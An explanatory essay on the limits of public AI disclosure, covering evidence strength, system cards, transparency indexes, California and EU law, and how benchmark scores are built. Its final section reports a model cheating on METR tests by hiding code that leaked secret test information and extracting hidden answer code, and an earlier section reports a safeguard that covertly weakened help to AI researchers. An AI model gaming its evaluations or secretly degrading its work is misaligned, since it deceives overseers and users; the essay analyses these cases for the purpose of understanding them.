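# What public disclosure and explanation of AI capabilities can and cannot establish

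## What is disclosed, and what it takes to establish a claim

Public disclosure of AI capabilities is the information that AI developers, and outsiders who study their products, release about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how dangerous they might be. Legislators use it to write rules, and ordinary users use it to decide whether to believe an AI's answer about their tax return. Almost none of these people can check this information by examining the product. Developers can't check it by reading their own code either, because of how they build these systems.

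A present-day AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and write the training program, but they do not set the weights by hand. The program runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and, wherever the output is wrong, adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The finished model's abilities lie in its weights, but a reader cannot tell from those billions of numbers whether the model can translate Finnish or find a hole in a bank's software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, which engineers build to a specification and then check against it. AI developers instead discover a model's abilities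 after training, mainly through evaluation, which means planned tests of what a system can do or how it behaves.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that official documents do not clearly distinguish models from systems. They proposed defining a model as the trained weights plus the network's layout, and a system as the model plus an interface and other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some of that software consists of safeguards, which are measures added around a model or trained into it to prevent harmful use or behaviour.

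A statement that is true of an AI system may not be true of the model it runs on. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data in training, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. The difference between system and model is greater when a developer publishes the weights, since people can then run the model without the company's filters or monitoring.

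The public learns about AI models and systems through six channels. Developers publish written reports: system cards, which cover one product's tests, risks and safeguards, and risk reports, in which the company argues how much danger its models pose. They also publish scores on standard sets of tasks and stage demonstrations. The systems produce explanations of their own answers, including the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they reply. Interpretability researchers study the network's internal computations. Outside evaluators, whom the developer does not employ, publish their findings. Developers control most of this information, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test the most advanced models, especially those used only inside the companies.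 Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

### Five claims that sound alike

Announcements tend to shift between five kinds of claim that need quite different evidence. Claims about a family dog show the differences. "The dog can jump the fence" takes one witnessed jump to establish. "The dog cannot jump the fence" takes much more, since a dog that never had a reason to try would also go a year without jumping. "The dog will not bite the postman" is a prediction about the temperament of a dog that is able to bite. "The muzzle will hold" is a claim about the muzzle rather than the dog. "The dog barked because it heard the doorbell" gives the cause of a single event, and the fact that the bark followed the bell does not quite prove it.

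An example of the first claim, that an AI system can do X, is that it can find a security flaw in a web browser. One success establishes this, provided nobody gave the system the answer. It establishes nothing more, because capability means what a system can do under favourable conditions. A system that succeeds once in fifty attempts has the capability but is of little use to a customer who gets one attempt.

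To show that the system *cannot* do X, someone has to infer from failed attempts that untried ones, with other prompts, better tools or more patience, would fail too. The third claim is that the system *will not* do X even though it can, as when a chatbot that could write a convincing scam email declines to. The evidence is past conduct, which has to carry over to situations nobody has observed. The claim that the safeguards hold depends on the filters and the monitoring, which people can test by attacking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that such attacks have become harder, though users still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. The last claim is that the system did X for reason R, as when a bank tells an applicant that its software turned down a loan because of income. That reason may be sensible and still have played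 no part in the decision.

Engineers already keep the middle three apart when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes an inability argument (the system lacks the ability to cause the harm) from a control argument (it has the ability, but controls stop it) and a trustworthiness argument (it has the ability and can be relied on not to use it). An inability argument fails once somebody demonstrates the ability, but a control argument holds until somebody gets past the controls. In 2025 several developers moved from inability arguments to control arguments because they could no longer exclude that new models might help novices to develop biological or chemical weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, and the public assurance then depended on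 those safeguards.

Lee and colleagues use terms from the same field that help in reading any disclosure. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For example, a table of failed attempts at a task is evidence, but the claim that the system cannot do the task follows only if there is an argument that the attempts were good enough.

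### How far evidence should move a reader

The usual measure of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that a new system is below some danger threshold. Of 1,000 such systems, 700 would be below the threshold and 300 above it. Suppose also that developers state that a system is below the threshold for 95% of the systems below it and, out of optimism or commercial pressure, for 80% of those above it. They would make 665 true statements and 240 false ones, so a reader who sees such a statement should be 665/905 confident, or about 73%. If the reader instead saw the result of a test that 95% of the systems below the threshold pass and only 10% of those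 above it pass, there would be 665 true passes and 30 false ones. A reader who sees a pass should then be 665/695 confident, or about 96%.

| Evidence | Probability if below the threshold | Probability if above it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 73% |
| Test passed | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 96% |

A safe system is equally likely to yield either piece of evidence, so the difference in their strength depends entirely on how often a dangerous system yields each. Disclosures seldom include that number. The reader's starting point also matters. A sceptic who begins at 30% gets to 34% after the statement and 80% after the test. A reader would learn more from the statement's absence. Only 35 safe systems and 60 dangerous ones go without it, so a developer's silence should lower the first reader's estimate from 70%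 to about 37%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for real company statements. But a disclosure with a ratio near one offers only reassurance, because it would be about equally likely whether or not the claim were true.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo bases an account of evidence on that neglected number. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo calls a claim severely tested only if it has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws, had there been any. If nobody has done anything to rule out the ways a claim could be false, its agreement with the data is not evidence for it. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". In the worked example, the test would have caught 90% of the dangerous systems, while the practice of issuing statements would have caught 20%.

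One of Mayo's cases shows that a check can look rigorous without having such power. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for cancer trials at Duke University in which a statistical model would predict which chemotherapy suited each patient. Researchers normally validate such a model on samples they held back while building it. According to a student who raised the alarm, the Duke team dropped over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, repeated the work and kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it, the model predicted no better than chance.

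Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that severity and the likelihood ratio are different things, for two reasons. The first is selection. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the one that came out well, the ratio calculated from that result is the same as if there had been no other tests. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, the defenders of ratio-based testing whom Mayo is answering, accept that their measure does not reflect the procedure behind the data, such as a decision to stop the experiment early. This objection does not apply to the worked example, but only because its percentages cover every step by which a pass reaches the reader, including the decision to publish. Someone who knows how hard a test was, but not how many others the developer ran, does not have those percentages.

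The second reason is that there may be many ways for a claim to be false. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the rival hypothesis that 90% are white by an infinite ratio, but it is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. The 10% in the example can involve the same problem. Suppose that the test always catches 270 of the 300 dangerous systems and never catches the other 30, which are dangerous in a different way. The overall pass rate for dangerous systems is still 10%, and a pass still raises confidence in safety to 96%. But a pass is no evidence against the undetectable kind of danger. All 30 of those systems pass, and their share rises from 3% of the systems tested to just over 4% of those that passed.

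A claim can be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they regarded the claim as well tested, around 2012. Similarly, it may be very probable that some small, cheap model cannot design a virus, but someone who says so has not reported a test.

### Trust, and the means of checking

Few people will do this arithmetic, and most have to decide whom to believe. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that public discussion of that decision should start with trustworthiness instead of trust. Trust is a response that people give or withhold, and they have to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. The question "do you trust AI companies?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the companies are being trusted to do. More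 trust is a poor aim in itself, since the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. O'Neill's example of good evidence is a shop that makes itself vulnerable to its customers by taking back socks without asking questions. In the terms used above, the promise has a decent likelihood ratio because a shop with bad socks could not afford to keep it.

Openness alone does not establish a claim. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that transparency destroys secrecy but may not reduce deception, and that people who know the public will read their words may write more blandly or massage the truth. Trust is well placed when a person can trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some check on it. Repeating the claim in ten newspapers does not make it better supported. O'Neill's observation that trust seems to have receded as transparency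 advanced is less secure, because elsewhere in the same lectures she doubts the opinion polls that report the decline. The point about checking does not depend on those polls.

O'Neill later sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which turned the idea into a standard for scientific data. Disclosure by itself has very little value, on this view, unless the information meets four conditions:

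- It is accessible: people can readily find it.
- It is intelligible to those who want to understand or scrutinise it, which means different versions for different audiences.
- It is assessable. Recipients can judge whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, how competent its source is, who paid for the work and what interests were in play.
- It is usable, at a minimum by other scientists, who can put the data to work themselves.

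The OPERA experiment shows how detailed disclosure can give outsiders what they need to show that a claim is wrong. In September 2011, physicists on the experiment found that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to central Italy seemed to travel faster than light. They published the result in unusual detail, and outsiders wrote more than 200 papers trying to explain or refute it, many of them about how the team had timed the flight. In February 2012, the team itself reported faults in a fibre-optic cable and a clock, so the outsiders don't deserve all the credit for the correction.

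*An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the working group, estimates that preparing data properly costs 1 to 10% of research funding, and warns that releasing information in bulk does not usually meet the standard. For AI, the fourth condition is the hardest to meet. A developer can publish a test score that anyone can find and understand, and say who ran the test, but still withhold the model version, tasks or settings that another laboratory would need to repeat it. There is sometimes good reason to withhold these details. The Royal Society accepted limits to openness to protect commercial interests, privacy, safety and security, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon involves more than one of these concerns.

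Whether a disclosure is intelligible or usable also depends on who is reading it. Users want to know what a system will do when they use it and where it tends to go wrong. Scientists need enough detail about the model and the test to run the test again. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that legislators need to know about effects on society and the economy, in a form that lets them compare companies, and that a benchmark score is unlikely to mean much to them. (Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes its own disclosure recommendations, though the observation hardly depends on that.) Journalists pass the information on to everybody else. O'Neill complained that newspapers reporting opinion polls pick the most dramatic figure and seldom mention ambiguities in the question, and test scores can similarly be reported without the conditions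 under which they were obtained.

In public comments to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, researchers at Berkeley said that long model cards and system cards were important but did not serve users or the people whom AI systems affect. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) recommends information at several depths, from a short standard label like the one on food packaging to technical detail for experts. It also favours a common format, because when every developer chooses its own, a reader who finds something missing cannot tell whether the company is hiding it or does not know it. NTIA expects some disclosures, such as those about large training runs, to go to the government in confidence. The public can judge only whether the officials who read those disclosures are competent and honest.

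## System cards, risk reports and disclosure laws

Developers tell the public about safety mostly through written reports. These date back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a document that accompanies a model and describes how it performs. After members of the group moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the site made the card a standard part of its model pages. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models whose weights anyone can copy. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had a safety section. Many of the safety sections contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, and nothing about what the developer had tested. The most popular models did not have fuller cards than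 the rest, as measured crudely by a count of safety-related terms.

The companies with the most capable models turned the card into a long safety report, at first voluntarily and not always on time. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish a report for every significant new model. In 2025, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no card. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested its model for dangerous abilities.

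Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how long these documents had become by June 2026. It runs to 319 pages. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without those safeguards to a small number of vetted partners. The chapter on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, takes up 119 pages, and another 56 pages report scores on capability tests. The rest covers weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards and the model's welfare.

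### How a card is made

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the Fable 5 card itself. Its staff test several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Company specialists write up the results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the new model changes Anthropic's risk assessment. Outside evaluators also took part, including the nonprofit METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte. The card gives Anthropic's summary of their findings.

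This process leaves the company many choices. Anthropic decided test by test whether to use the version with safeguards or the one without, and noted which it had used. It took most figures for rival models from the rivals' own publications. It used an earlier snapshot, trained not to refuse requests, for much of its weapons-related testing. According to a footnote, the company never directly compared this snapshot with the finished model but expected the relevant abilities to be similar. Anthropic also reserves the right to give less detail on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place.

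Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its models and safeguards together, and the company does not necessarily issue one with each model release. A new model's system card explains how the model changes the assessment in the last risk report, so readers need both documents to see how much danger Anthropic thinks its products pose.

The biology chapter shows what a detailed card can establish. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 is below the threshold at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and published the evidence against it. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three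 teams that had one. Readers can see that six teams are very few and that the task was defensive, and they can still disagree with the company about the threshold. Most of them cannot repeat the exercise, because Fable 5 routes advanced biology requests to an older model.

An unfavourable result like this one is stronger evidence than a favourable one, since a company bent on looking safe would have left it out. (The argument is weaker for results that also make the product sound impressive.)

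Developers also leave out details to prevent misuse, stop people from bypassing filters or protect trade secrets. The Fable 5 card describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text that other models generated. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that key sections of Anthropic's risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, remain redacted, even though it regards that release as an example of the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic's policy is to keep redactions to a minimum and give outside reviewers a private version.

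### Counting what companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, each with a written standard for sufficient disclosure. One indicator covers the main sources of a certain kind of training data, and others cover the computing power used to build the model. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven supplied a report on their own practices. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent, and discussed the results with companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

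The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Some of the rest reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Another part may reflect less willingness to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

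The index measures whether a company has published information, and a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. A company that frankly described a dangerous model would outscore one that published nothing about a harmless model. But the index is useful for identifying what outsiders cannot check. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model may have seen the answers. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and components.

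### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

A disclosure rule can fail even when a company publishes everything the rule requires. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that can cause this. The paper is about training data disclosure, but much of its argument also applies to safety reports.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule requires companies to disclose and what they would need to disclose to fulfill its purpose. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her posts in a medical forum learns almost nothing from the answer "yes". She would need a way to look up a particular document in the dataset, which the law does not provide.

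The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring disclosure and being able to ensure that it is accurate. Outsiders can rarely verify a summary of training data by questioning the model, since a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. Questioning it also cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Shen and colleagues suggest that workers, suppliers or consumers who know that a statement is wrong may have to prompt checks.

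The impact gap is that even accurate disclosures may change nothing. Developers may carry on as before, and the public may not read or understand the documents, one of which is a 319-page system card. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider had made this complaint about mandatory disclosure in general long before that card was written.

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the specification gap for safety claims in detail. They list five common types of claim and, for each, give an invented example, the material needed to check the claim, and what developers usually leave out.

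| Type of claim | Example | Needed to check it | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a standard test | Prompts, judging method, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Improvement through training | Training cut toxic output by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, the original model, test procedure | Scoring model and test procedure |
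| Attack by outside experts | Experts found no help with weapons above the threshold | Protocol, scope of the test, the threshold and the reason for it | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the model's written principles, scoring rules, model version | The attempts and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

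The table mainly illustrates that more consequential claims tend to come with less evidence. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, but almost never the tests behind a claim that a model is safe enough to release. The table describes typical practice and is not based on a count of cases. A good system card gives more evidence than the last row describes.

Their remedy is a rule for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper and, by default, publish what others need to repeat the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the authors would publish a summary and justify what they had removed. If even that were impossible, the authors could mention the claim as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold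 or fit for release. The rule would allow secrecy but limit what authors could argue from evidence nobody else had checked, which seems fair. But a conference can set conditions only for papers submitted to it, so the rule wouldn't cover the system cards that companies publish on their own websites.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By the time such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report on it. The report, which can be a system card, must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must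 add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks, follow it, and justify any material change to it within 30 days.

The risk assessments cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This part of SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish the finding in the Fable 5 card that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

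SB 53 does not require anyone to check the published reports. The state's emergency services office receives confidential reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk counts as a violation unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A California State Assembly analysis describes a stricter earlier draft with yearly outside audits from 2030, and a later California Legislature analysis records amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed the assessments of internal use from public view.

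In September 2026 California enacted two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. One of the sponsors argued that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws do not require any developer to have an audit, despite that headline. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that developers have an incentive to get one because it may reduce their legal liability. On 18 November the state published recommendations for more legislation, including continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). As of December 2026, state law requires a large developer in California to publish its conclusions about catastrophic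 risk and forbids it to mislead, but does not require it to submit those conclusions to an auditor.

The European Union's AI Act requires less public disclosure but gives a regulator more power to check on providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and have a copyright policy. They must also publish a summary of their training content. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template for this summary covers public and private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it also requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of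 large-scale harm, but Article 53 does not require them to publish any safety test results.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the recipients had not published a training summary, a year after the rules began to apply. Other requests dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written on 2 December by Mätzler,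 a lawyer who represents model providers, interprets the requests as a sign that a cooperative period was over.

Ordinary Europeans have little part in this checking. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build on a model have a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. An author who suspects that a training summary is false therefore depends on one of these companies or insiders to notice and report it.

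### The burden on small developers

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues against broad disclosure mandates on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Perault says mandates would entrench the biggest firms, because a large company can divide compliance work among thousands of lawyers while a startup may have none. If each American state writes its own rules, a startup could face dozens of different obligations, with penalties for mistakes. Perault also argues that a duty to speculate about future harms would violate the American constitution's protection of free speech, and cites two cases in which a federal appeals court blocked Californian disclosure rules for internet companies. Perault instead proposes a short fact sheet with items such as the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports and its scores on well-established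 tests.

The complaint that disclosure rules burden small companies mostly does not apply to SB 53. The legislature wrote into the law that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a startup that has not trained a model above the computing threshold has nothing to publish. The complaint applies more to the European rules, which cover every provider of a general-purpose model, although Article 53 exempts some openly released models from the documentation duties. The Transparency Index gives some reason to doubt that only giant companies can be open. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google or Meta, ranked just behind IBM, which came first. But they sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than the public does.

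The constitutional argument does not depend on size, and it applies most strongly to the assessments of catastrophic risk, which are the most useful part of the Californian reports. Perault's fact sheet would be cheap to produce and easy to read. But it would not include risk assessments or safeguards, and a safeguard caused the biggest dispute over the Fable 5 card.

### The silent safeguard in Fable 5

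The system card Anthropic published with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 contained a paragraph about people who use the model to develop advanced AI, for example by building systems that train large models or by designing AI chips. Anthropic has since removed the paragraph, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it. According to the paragraph, Fable 5 would deliberately give these users weaker help, and "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By contrast, when a request triggered the biology or cybersecurity safeguards, an older model handled it and the user saw a notice.

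Researchers objected in public within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety talk to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hobbling everyone else's. The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

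Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go openly to the older Opus 4.8, or, if they arrive through the API, are returned with a reason for the refusal. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to abolish this kind of refusal. The post also reproduces Anthropic's explanation that it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build. Anthropic added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and interfere with fewer innocent requests, and it warned users to expect more false alarms after the change.

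Disclosure closed the impact gap here for fairly clear reasons. The paragraph made a specific claim about the product, the people affected were experts who would read a system card closely, and the company could fix the problem in days. The card was also almost the only way to find out that the model had been weakened, because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell a weakened model from one that is bad at the task. Outsiders still could not check the 0.03% figure.

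Unfortunately, the affair may also have taught companies that disclosure invites criticism. Anthropic was criticized because it had described what it was doing. A company that weakened its model's answers in the same way and published nothing would probably have avoided criticism, and its customers would have assumed that the model was not very good at designing chips.

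## What a capability score shows

A company announcing a new model usually leads with a few scores on capability tests. To produce a score, testers choose the tasks, give the model instructions and tools, decide how many attempts it gets and what counts as success, and combine the results into one number. Other reasonable choices would have given the same model a different score.

### From task to headline

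The choice of tasks can decide which company's model ranks first. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on this scale, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a customer choosing a model to write software.

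Testers also favour tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the nonprofit evaluator METR's own list of ways in which its coding tasks differ from ordinary work. A program marks every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong, since some of the tasks would take a programmer a full day. But most of the features missing from the tasks would make them harder, so a model will probably do worse at ordinary work than on the test.

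Instructions and tools come next. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will solve problems that it would fail if it had to answer straight off. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 on another combined index, in 61% less time and at roughly half the estimated cost. The result was for "max reasoning", and a customer who runs the model on a lower setting has not bought that score. (Testers call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation.)

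The number of attempts a model gets can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of attempts, and attempts are independent. It scores 20% with one attempt per problem, 89% (1 − 0.8^10) if one success in ten attempts is enough, and 0.8% if it must succeed on all of three attempts. In practice the spread is narrower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not independent. The 89% is a fair description when software can pick out the right answer, as when a program either runs or crashes, but it is misleading when a person would have to read all ten answers.

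Someone also has to decide what counts as success. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from real freelance projects and at first marked the results against detailed checklists. A design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, so they switched to asking trained graders whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

The score on the same projects also depends on whether it measures the number completed or their value. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, but the average was $633 because a few were very expensive. An agent that completed exactly the cheaper half would score 50% by number and at most about 17% by value. The paper defines both measures and uses the number of projects for its headline score.

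### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

METR's best-known summary figure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on a coding task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t can be written as

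p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon, which matters more to anyone who has to rely on the model, is h × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but if b is 0.6, it is only a tenth. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in reliability. The curve itself is also a choice. METR (2026) estimated that, for recent models, other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

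The measured horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. The version of the test that METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. In an older result, according to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it completed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve.

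In June 2026 METR ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. METR found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests its work had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

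METR then had to decide what to do with those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which would have drawn a great deal of attention.

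METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The two higher estimates also lie far outside the range that the tasks can measure. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a stricter prompt might have produced a different figure.

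METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and fell below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a successful measurement would have been. OpenAI supplied the scores, and an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks the trend, which is the case a safety test most needs to catch. The firmest finding is that GPT-5.6 Sol can find and exploit flaws in the software that is testing it, since a few recorded instances of cheating are enough to establish that.

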